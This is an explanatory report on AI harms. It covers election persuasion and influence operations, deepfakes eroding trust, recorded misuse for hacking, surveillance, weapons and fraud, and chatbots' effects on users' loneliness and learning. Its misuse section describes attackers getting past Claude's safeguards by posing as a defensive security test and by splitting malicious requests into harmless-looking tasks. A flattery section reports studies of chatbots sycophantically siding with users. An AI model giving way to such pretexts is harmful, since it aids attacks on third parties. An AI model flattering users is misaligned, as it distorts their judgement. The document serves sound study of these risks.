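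A shift of 1.7 points could still decide a close race. If everyone who changed their mind moved from one candidate to the other, the gap would change by 3.4 points, enough for a candidate 3 points behind to win. If they were instead undecided people who would otherwise have stayed home, the gap would change by only about half as much. Even a tiny effect can decide the closest races. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. A rainy afternoon or a badly designed ballot could also have decided a race that close, so it would be odd to call AI persuasion uniquely dangerous for that reason.

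A powerful new campaign tool can change many voters' minds without changing many election results, partly because opponents persuade voters too. Suppose one campaign draws 5% of voters into an open conversation with its chatbot, its rival draws 3%, and each conversation has the 21-point effect. The campaigns move the vote 1.05 and 0.63 points in opposite directions, for a net shift of 0.42 points. If they reached equal shares of voters, the net shift would be zero.

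Opposing campaigns' persuasion cancels out only if both sides have the tool and can reach the same people. Republican groups paid for 90% of the AI advertisements in 2026, so one party can adopt a technology well before the other. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a harder case, in which every campaign has access to persuasive AI but the company that built it decides which positions it argues for. A campaign can answer a rival's advertisement with one of its own, but it can't insert a reply into a company's chatbot. The danger would then depend mainly on how many people use a single company's product to decide how to vote. That number is small now but worth watching. In the last row of the table, where it reaches 30% of voters, a one-sided open campaign could decide most competitive races, though it would also be very hard to hide.

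### Covert influence operations

Governments and political groups can use AI to run fake accounts even if they can't change a popular chatbot. In May 2024, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted five such operations, based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel, which had used its models for tasks such as writing comments, translating articles and fixing code. It rated their reach on a six-step scale, and none scored above 2, the rating for operations that post on several platforms but don't spread to genuine communities. AI made the operations more productive, but hardly anyone saw what they posted.

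If such an operation reached 10,000 real voters and somehow affected all of them as much as the 21-point conversation did, it would move 2,100 votes. Those votes would decide nothing if they were spread across a large country, but they could decide a close local race if they were all in one district. This fits the Reuters Institute's suggestion that fakes matter most where little other information circulates.

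These records cover only the operations a company catches, which are likely to be the clumsier ones. They are also old. Operations in 2024 mostly posted text and hoped someone would read it, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert operations now use AI to hold two-way conversations with the public. With AI, an operation is no longer limited by how many people it can employ to talk to strangers, but it still has to find strangers who will reply. Platforms control who can open accounts and send messages, and may check identities more strictly as AI improves. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the number of people who see a piece of online content varies far more than how persuasive it is, so for mass persuasion the size of the audience can matter more than the quality of the argument.

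### When people stop believing genuine evidence

All of these estimates concern people who believe something false or change their minds because of AI. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that the bigger worry is that bad actors can dismiss something real as another deepfake.

Suppose 100 damaging recordings of politicians circulate in a year and two are fake. A viewer who can't tell the difference has good reason to believe any one of them, since 98% are genuine. If fakes increase to 98 while genuine recordings stay at 98, the same viewer should give each recording only a 50% chance of being real. Trust can fall this way even if no fake fools anyone. Politicians who really did what a recording shows benefit most, because their denials become more believable.

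In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of the crowd at a Harris rally was AI-made. Thousands of people had attended and many had taken pictures, so reporters could easily refute him. A recording of a private conversation, with one source and no other witnesses, would be much harder to defend against such a claim.

Experiments and election results are both poor at detecting this harm. An experiment compares people who talked to a persuasive chatbot with people who didn't, but both groups have heard about the same fakes. If that has made both groups more doubtful of genuine recordings, comparing them won't reveal it. And if supporters of both parties dismiss true evidence against their own candidate, the election result may not change, even though voters are less able to hold either candidate to account.

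Labels on AI-made advertisements would only partly help. Cailin O'Connor, who studies the theory of knowledge at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that an advertisement can keep its emotional effect even when viewers know AI made it. Labels also don't help when someone calls a genuine recording a fake.

Distrust could also make elections harder to run. In a survey that Bode and Groome describe, election officials' main concerns were whether AI gives accurate information about elections and whether AI-made content will undermine public trust in the process. Officials regard trust as their most valuable asset, and they can't control what chatbots and image generators produce. If a losing candidate's supporters believe that footage of an orderly count is fake, officials have few other ways to convince them. The same distrust would also affect other emergencies, for example if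 people refused to believe genuine footage of a disaster. Kasirzadeh and Bales describe this kind of interaction, in which one harm leaves a society less able to deal with the next.

The evidence for this harm so far is mostly that experts and election officials expect it, which doesn't show that voters have stopped believing genuine recordings. Some extra doubt is healthy, since a viewer who distrusts an anonymous clip will often be right. The Reuters Institute also suggests that a flood of AI content could raise demand for authentic material, which would benefit news organisations that can show where a recording came from.

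Researchers could distinguish healthy doubt from harmful distrust by showing people a mix of genuine and fake recordings every year and asking which they believe. People would be adapting well if they believed fewer of the fakes over time but just as many of the genuine recordings. If they believed fewer of both, voters would be losing a way to learn what their politicians had done, even if no fake had changed any votes.

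## What recorded misuse of AI consists of

Besides covert influence campaigns, AI companies, police forces and journalists have documented people using AI to break into computers, spy on dissidents, write software for weapons and cheat strangers out of their savings. AI would be adding a new kind of danger if most of these cases were attacks that nobody could have carried out before, but if they were mostly old crimes done faster, misuse so far would be largely everyday assistance to criminals.

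*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an early study by researchers at Google DeepMind, sorted about 200 incidents that the media had reported between January 2023 and March 2024. In roughly nine out of ten, people had used abilities that the systems offered to anyone, instead of attacking the systems. Many impersonated someone or faked evidence, usually to sway opinion, commit fraud or make money, and few needed much technical skill. But journalists mostly notice misuse that the public can see, such as a cloned voice, and rarely learn that a hacker asked a chatbot to fix a bug. AI companies can see such requests on their own services and have since published much more about them.

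### What hackers ask for

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that malicious users, like everyone else, most often want AI's help with research and troubleshooting. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described attackers and scammers adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), all Anthropic employees, give the most detailed count in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of intruders' methods. About 69% of the accounts had used Claude to develop tools, usually malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move between computers inside a network they had already entered.

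All 13,873 actions that the researchers recorded fitted the catalogue. But they were sorting actions into an existing list, so this is weaker evidence against new kinds of attack than it sounds. They point out that the list has no entry for an AI agent that plans and carries out a chain of steps on its own, and using such an agent is what set the most dangerous user apart.

That user was a group that Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) had already described. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Chinese state backed the group, which tried to break into about 30 organisations. The group convinced Claude that the work was a defensive security test, and Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation. If people would otherwise have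 done that work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. Yet the group used only about 30 of the catalogue's techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts did.

Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The score adds together how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm followed or could have followed. Unlike an expected loss, the score can be above zero for an attack with no chance of success. The researchers added rather than multiplied because they wanted to notice a user who had written working malware but had not yet attacked anyone. That is sensible for deciding whom to investigate, but it means the increase in risky accounts doesn't measure a rise in harm.

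Misuse may not have grown more serious by that much either. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the change. They also studied only accounts with enough detail to classify, and users who do more leave more detail. Still, over the year, requests for help inside a victim's network became somewhat more common and requests to develop tools somewhat less common, which would fit a shift from using AI to prepare attacks to using it to carry them out.

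### Speed, scale and depth

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it. It looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation, using cases rather than scores as evidence for each.

The most visible effect of AI in recorded misuse is speed. One criminal group went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malicious software and, if so, rebuild it until they could not. Defenders used to slow such groups down every time they learned to recognise a tool, and they may now lose that advantage.

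Scale shows up in how few people ran large operations:

| Operation | People Anthropic found behind it | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking European political parties and related bodies | one activist | 42 targets, at least 14 of them entered |
| Espionage from Hunan, China | a small team, including two undergraduates | about 50 organisations targeted |
| Phone surveillance in Mali | one consultant, working for the state | about 25 million SIM cards |
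| Fake dating apps | one studio, with hired workers | at least 25,000 people in two weeks |

Depth, the vaguest of the three, seems in these cases to mean how far a person can get into systems they don't understand. Some criminals gave an AI agent a stolen password and a general goal, such as finding customer data, and let it work out how the victim's network was arranged.

Nobody ran the same campaigns without AI for comparison, so Anthropic's claim that they would have needed many skilled people a year earlier is an expert's judgement. Some of the people were also far from novices. Anthropic links the Russian group to one that Western researchers have tracked for years, and one of the Hunan students had been an intern at a security company. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* sums up the report as showing that AI has removed the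 skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers. The cases support a smaller claim, that some lone operators can now do a great deal.

Anthropic reports that the intruders relied on stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and deceptive emails, and that no operation depended on an entirely novel technique. But AI made the attacks cheaper. Suppose breaking into a small charity takes $10,000 of a hacker's labour and has a 10% chance of earning $50,000. The expected return is $5,000, so the hacker leaves the charity alone. If AI cuts the labour to $1,000, the attack becomes worth trying, and the charity needs defences it could previously do without.

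The main exception to "old crimes done faster" is the discovery of unknown flaws in software. The Hunan team's automated research found more than a dozen possible flaws in one month. In May Google reported the first case in which it believed criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a flaw nobody else knew about. The criminals planned to use the attack on many victims at once, but Google may have stopped them by discovering it beforehand. The attack still needed a valid username and password. Hackers have always looked for unknown flaws, but few people could find them, which used to limit how many attackers had one.

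### Surveillance and weapons

Governments have used AI mainly to do familiar surveillance with fewer people. Anthropic reports that a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Another operator, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to write to people in Syria in the local dialect and try to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters there. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that states could now spy at lower cost but were still watching the same people, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

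Surveillance that takes fewer people could still change how a state treats its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government's need for willing officials helps keep it in check, and an intelligence service that replaces teams of analysts with one office needs fewer of them. In Mali, the law requires a court order before the security service can obtain certain phone records. The consultant removed that requirement from the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the system was already running in Mali on local models, so the ban didn't stop it.

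Surveillance of this kind fits neither side of the comparison well. The help was ordinary software engineering and no single disaster followed, but anyone the security service detains because of a dossier suffers severe harm. It looks most like accumulative risk, except that someone intends the harm.

The conventional weapons cases also consisted largely of programming and office work. Anthropic describes six of them, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group ran several copies of Claude as a small engineering team, with one writing guidance software, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which seems to have failed, and within hours asked Claude why. In Russia, a few freelancers worked on software for a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, without a human decision. They tested it in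 simulation and put some of the code on real circuit boards.

The people designing weapons already had expertise and access to hardware, so AI mostly replaced the software engineers they would otherwise have had to hire. Anthropic has no evidence that the Yemeni group put a working weapon into service. These cases show that weapons programmes use AI for ordinary coding help, but not how much sooner any of them will succeed as a result.

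### Fraud and the share that involves AI

AI replaced almost all the human labour in the fake dating apps. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps on which about three quarters of the profiles belonged to AI characters, and users paid to keep chatting. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, by Anthropic's count, or more than 90 for each of the 25,000 people Anthropic identified. Hired workers handled the video calls, which would otherwise have exposed the deception. No single chat revealed the fraud, because the model's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app.

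Other scammers use AI for office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to invent dating profiles, translate messages to victims, forge documents, draft staff announcements and keep records of workers' debts and fines. Some of those workers may have been trafficking victims. The network may have contacted hundreds of people. Its members mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't confirm those losses.

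In its annual report for 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted just over a million complaints, with losses of almost $21 billion. About 22,000 of the complaints (roughly 2%) involved AI, with losses of about $893 million (roughly 4% of the total).

The 4% could be too low or too high an estimate of what AI added. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and a message translated by a chatbot looks like any other. But many of the victims who did notice AI might have lost their money anyway. If swindlers used AI in half of all these frauds and it raised their takings by 10%, AI would have added about $950 million, which is close to the FBI's figure only by coincidence.

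Reported losses more than doubled between 2020 and 2022, from about $4.2 billion to about $10.3 billion, before scammers had ChatGPT. They doubled again by 2025. AI may have helped sustain the growth, but the totals aren't evidence that it did, because they would look much the same if it hadn't.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, about seven times the total losses in the FBI's AI-related complaints for 2025. Any total for losses from AI misuse therefore depends heavily on whether this theft counts. The theft exceeds the $1 billion in damage that defines a major attack in the Belfer Center's pre-mortem, but it is far below the $100 billion that Saeri and colleagues require for a catastrophe.

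The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for the Binance theft, The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). According to Futurism's November 2026 account of Binance's own investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool belonging to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that only the hijacked tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI.

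AI's share of the loss depends on how likely the thieves would have been to succeed if Binance had never had the tool. If their chance was 90%, AI added an expected $630 million, and if it was 10%, AI added almost $5.7 billion. A high chance is plausible because the FBI blamed the same hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, but that theft was a quarter of the size and from a different company.

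Binance was also harmed by its own everyday use of AI. When a company gives an AI assistant access to its systems so that staff can work faster, it creates another way into those systems. Anthropic found criminals exploiting other companies' use of AI by stealing their access keys for AI services. The criminals could sell the keys or use them to run further attacks that the victim paid for and that appeared to come from the victim. One group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. These targets didn't exist a few years ago, though the techniques may be old, and there will be more such targets as more firms adopt AI.

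### What the records leave out

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse", and readers who treat them as representative will overestimate how sophisticated the average wrongdoer is. Even so, several of these cases failed or achieved little, and most of the influence operations attracted almost no real audience.

By contrast, undetected misuse makes the recorded total too low. Careful people leave fewer traces, so records probably miss the most capable groups more often than the clumsy ones. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network only after a lead from WhatsApp, which suggests that chat records alone may not reveal an organised fraud. Detection rates also change over time. If a company catches 20% of misuse one year and 40% the next, its count will double even if the amount of misuse stays the same.

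Each developer also sees only how its own models are used. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), attackers combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages, so one company could see a harmless translation while a rival's model writes the threat. Nobody sees what people do with a model they have downloaded. The groups behind the drone software in Russia and the missile work in Yemen can continue elsewhere after a ban, and Anthropic has evidence that the Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that didn't rely on Claude.

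The companies also have commercial interests. Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reported a warning from Google in September. Two months later, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described attackers shifting to autonomous attacks and also promoted the company's own AI defences. Google can be right about the threat and still gain from publicising it. Press coverage adds little independent confirmation, since most of it retells the companies' accounts.

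Because of these gaps, no one can calculate a rate of misuse or the total harm from the published cases. The cases are much better evidence of what is possible, since one well-documented example is enough to show that a single consultant can build a national surveillance system with AI, even if that consultant is unusual.

### How routine help can add up to a severe attack

A Russian procurement manager used Claude to look up suppliers, draft requests for prices and prepare tender documents. Anthropic notes that each request seemed mundane, but together they were an attempt to get goods with military uses past European export controls. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten of an Iranian hacker's openly malicious requests, but it refused less reliably when the hacker split the work into small, harmless-looking web development tasks.

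A severe attack could consist largely of help like this. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which have to succeed, and the attackers have the same chance at each:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |

If an attack requires ten successful steps, AI help that raises the chance of success at each step from 50% to 60% makes the whole attack about six times as likely to succeed. An evaluator who checked only for dramatic help with one dangerous task could miss this, because the improvement at any single step is modest.

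The same arithmetic shows that the argument fails when one step stays very hard. If suppliers will sell a necessary material to only one in a thousand people who try to buy it, the attack can't succeed more than 0.1% of the time, however much AI helps with the other nine steps. Real steps also aren't independent, since people who are bad at one are often bad at the next. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices is another reason for caution, because help with the steps didn't increase the number who finished.

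AI also reduces the number of people an attack needs. Suppose each member of a group has a 5% chance of refusing at a crucial moment or going to the police. The chance that nobody does is about 60% in a group of ten and 90% in a group of two. Plotters who needed translators, programmers and researchers have always risked recruiting someone who would refuse or report them. A model trained to refuse might provide similar protection against an openly murderous request, but not against a request to translate a supplier's email.

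Everyday assistance and dramatic misuse therefore overlap, since AI's whole contribution to an attack that kills thousands could be mundane help. None of the recorded cases is an attack on that scale. They support most of the argument by showing small groups using AI to do the work of translators, analysts and engineers, but they don't show AI supplying anything that money and staff couldn't already provide.

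Reviewing a whole account can reveal misuse that isn't apparent from any single reply. Anthropic recognised the procurement scheme because one customer's requests, read together, described sanctions evasion. This works only if the customer makes the requests through one account with one provider, and it requires the provider to keep and read what customers write.

### The same help for defenders

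Potential victims can use AI too. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to run them. But counting conversations is a poor way to measure harm, because one conversation may produce a script that a swindler sends to hundreds of people, while another protects a single person who was already suspicious enough to ask.

In computer security, defenders and attackers are often both trying to find the flaws in a program. Google uses an AI agent called Big Sleep to look for flaws in software and another tool, CodeMender, to fix them. A defender who searches first, with a tool as good as the attacker's, may leave the attacker little to find. Developers can help by giving defenders access to abilities they withhold from others. Guru and colleagues describe an Anthropic programme that lets verified security workers use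 Claude for tasks that its safeguards might otherwise block. Anthropic also tests what its most capable model can do in cybersecurity before releasing it widely.

Even when a software company finds a flaw before attackers do, customers are protected only once they install the fix. Publishing the fix also reveals where the flaw was, and criminals already rush to exploit such flaws before customers update. If customers take 30 days to install a fix and attackers take 20 days to learn to exploit the flaw, customers are exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, customers are exposed for 29 days. Writing the fix ten times faster with AI would not shorten that period, because it starts after the fix is published.

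Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends heavily on how quickly ordinary organisations update their systems. Large cloud companies can update their servers within hours, but a hospital may need weeks to check that an update won't stop its equipment from working. AI could shorten that check by testing updates overnight on a copy of the hospital's systems.

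## What everyday use does to the people who use AI

Nearly all of AI's billion users don't want to hurt anyone, but some may be harmed by their own use of it. A chatbot might feed a user's delusions, take up time the user once spent with friends, or do so much of a student's homework that the student learns nothing. If even a tiny share of users were harmed in these ways, that would be a large number of people.

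### Counting users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so the shares can't be added together.

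ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. In *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, the Australian Psychological Society calculated that this meant 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with possible suicidal plans. At the same rates, a billion users would include 700,000 people in the first group and 1.5 million in the second. The rates may have changed since then, and OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly as its methods improved.

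Many of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's figure would have been in distress without ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't measure how many people it harmed. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 3.8 million American adults, or 1.5%, made a suicide plan in 2022. If each of them had a plan for five weeks of the year, about 0.14% of adults would have one in any given week. The five weeks are a guess, and many people would never tell a chatbot about their plans. Still, a service with hundreds of millions of users could have a figure like OpenAI's even if it had no effect on anyone.

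The software that finds these conversations also makes mistakes, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms to avoid missing real cases. Suppose 0.05% of users had suicidal plans and the software caught them all, but it also wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users. It would flag about 0.15% of users, and two thirds of them would have no such plans.

The harm that AI adds depends on how much it changes people's risk. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion AI users would die by suicide each year even if AI had no effect. If AI raised their risk by 11%, it would cause about 10,000 deaths a year, the number used for everyday harm in the earlier break-even example. If it lowered their risk by 11%, it would prevent about as many, and OpenAI's percentages are compatible with either effect.

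Some evidence suggests that chatbots can help their users. In a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, about 3% of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. These were self-reports, and nobody knows what would have happened to the students without Replika. The same uncertainty applies to a user who gets worse while talking to a chatbot.

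OpenAI also reported that an update to its model had cut unsatisfactory replies in these sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. These figures measure the quality of the chatbot's replies, not their effect on users.

### Trials of chatbots and loneliness

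Researchers can avoid the base-rate problem by deciding at random who uses a chatbot. They have done this mostly to study loneliness, which is common enough to measure in a few hundred people.

Several results are positive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which a companion chatbot eased loneliness more than watching YouTube or journaling, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief was temporary. In a separate six-week study, college students who used a wellness chatbot ended with better emotional and general well-being than those who didn't.

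Other trials found no effect on loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. The two groups did not differ in loneliness or social health at the end. The chatbot group felt a stronger desire for company midway through, but the difference had disappeared by the last day.

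Researchers at the University of British Columbia asked 296 first-year students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did, though it improved students' mood. The researchers point out that first-year students have many chances to meet people, so a chatbot might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

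In a much larger trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of an open model to make it warmer or colder towards the user. The 2,028 British adults in the trial each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warm versions neither improved nor worsened people's emotional or social health compared with the cold ones.

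The warm versions did make people more attached. Participants were sadder when conversations ended, and more of them wanted AI companionship in the future. Kirk and colleagues also checked whether people wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependence. They estimated that the warm versions produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people. At that rate, there would be about 43 million extra cases among a billion users. But the pattern is a trend in a few weeks of ratings, not a diagnosis, and the trial compared warm AI with cold AI, so it doesn't show how many cases AI adds compared with no AI.

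Heavy users often look worse off. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent longer on it ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. The researchers assigned the kind of conversation at random, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked longer. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

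The best evidence of harm comes from an experiment in which people gave up AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They paid one group to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other for a single day, and a browser extension blocked 36 AI services. The two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more than the other group's, and they were still less lonely two weeks after the trial. They also saw more people in person and worked about as many hours as before.

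An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small and would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. Across many users, though, an effect of that size could make many more people severely lonely. If 10% of people would be severely lonely without AI, and AI made everyone lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations, the share would rise to about 11.9%, or 19 million more people per billion.

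The result isn't strong enough to support that multiplication. The effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about twice the estimate. Participants knew what they were giving up and may have expected to feel better. About 86% of the two-week group finished the trial, compared with 74% of the other group, although correcting for this gave similar results. Mood and general well-being did not improve. The trial excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have left out both the people who benefit most from it and those who depend on it most.

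The trial does suggest how practical help could make people lonelier. Some participants turned to family for recipes or to colleagues for ideas. Someone who asks a chatbot how to cook a stew instead of phoning a parent gets an answer faster but misses a conversation. This could also explain why trials that add a chatbot find little harm. Ten minutes of chatting a day may replace nothing important, while a tool someone has relied on for years may have replaced many small exchanges. Zhao and colleagues found larger reductions in loneliness among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, which fits that explanation.

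### Flattery and judgement

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some test cases came from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In a set of cases where the forum had decided against the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

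Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. On a seven-point scale, the flattered group rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more. In another experiment, telling participants that the advice came from an AI rather than a person made no difference.

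These are large effects for one conversation, and the flattering chatbot endorsed people about as often as commercial ones did. But the study measured people's intentions right after the conversation, not whether they later apologised. It also compared two chatbots with each other, not with a friend someone might otherwise have asked, who may flatter too, though probably less.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment in which 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or used none. People with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent as much time with other people as before, felt no less understood by them,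 and did not become less humble about their own opinions. In a further experiment, 55% of people who tried all three styles chose the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

Developers who train models on first impressions may therefore make them too flattering. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people at first found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful. A company might choose a different version of its chatbot if it tested for a month instead of a day.

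*Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people reported following AI advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly, so users don't accept everything a chatbot tells them. That gives them some protection against foolish advice, but less against flattery, which people tend to find convincing.

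### Learning and skill

A student who gets the right answer from a chatbot may learn less than one who struggles with the problem. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *PNAS* study of nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. After a mathematics lesson, students practised with their books alone, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a tutoring version that gave hints teachers helped write. They then took an exam without AI.

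| Practice method | Practice scores, compared with books alone | Exam scores, compared with books alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | no clear difference |

Many students asked the ordinary chatbot for the answer. They did not realise that they had learned less, just as the METR developers wrongly thought AI had sped them up. The tutoring version avoided this harm, so the outcome depended on the product's design as well as on the use of AI.

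A well-designed AI tutor can also help students learn more. Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard had 194 physics students learn one topic at home from an AI tutor and another in an active class, and varied which came first. The students learned about twice as much from the tutor, and in less time. The tests came right after the lessons, so they don't measure how much students remembered months later. The tutor was also built on a carefully written course, which most students asking a chatbot for help don't have.

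Experienced professionals may lose skills too. Some doctors who perform colonoscopies use AI that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

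A fall of six percentage points could mean missed cancers, but the study doesn't prove that AI caused it. Nobody assigned the tool at random, and the patients examined without AI before and after its introduction may have differed. The doctors may also have been busier afterward. The tool is not a chatbot, so the result applies to general-purpose AI only by analogy.

Losing a skill also matters less if the tool is always there. Suppose an AI raises adenoma detection by six points when it is running, and relying on it lowers detection by six points when it isn't. A hospital would gain if the AI ran in more than half of examinations and lose if it ran in fewer. In randomised trials, doctors have generally found more adenomas while using such tools. The danger is greatest where people have AI for routine work but not for emergencies, or where they need the old skill to notice that the AI is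 wrong.

### Young people and AI companions

Children and teenagers are still forming friendships and learning basic skills, so any effect on them could last longer. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

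About 93% of the young people had at least one strong friendship in person, and 33% had an AI companion. Even if everyone in the remaining 7% had an AI companion, at least 26% of the sample would have both, so most young people with an AI companion also have a strong friendship in person.

Other surveys had broadly similar results. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports on an 11-country survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, in which more than a third of young people had an AI companion. Most of them said they could open up to it more easily than to certain friends or family members. In the United States, a survey by the children's media group Common Sense Media found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, according to OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots, new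 research shows* (2026).

None of these surveys can show whether AI makes young people lonely. Many were already lonely, and *Nearly half of young adults report loneliness in eight-country study* (Parker, 2026) shows how common the problem is. Lonely people have more reason to try an AI companion, so a survey would find more loneliness among companion users even if the companions helped. The surveys do show how many people a small effect could reach and how young some of them are. The trials recruited mostly adults, so their results may not hold for a ten-year-old.

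### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. As Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harm.

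OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. It had announced some of its measures a year earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to models that follow safety rules more consistently. It also planned stronger protections for teenagers and a way for users to add trusted contacts.

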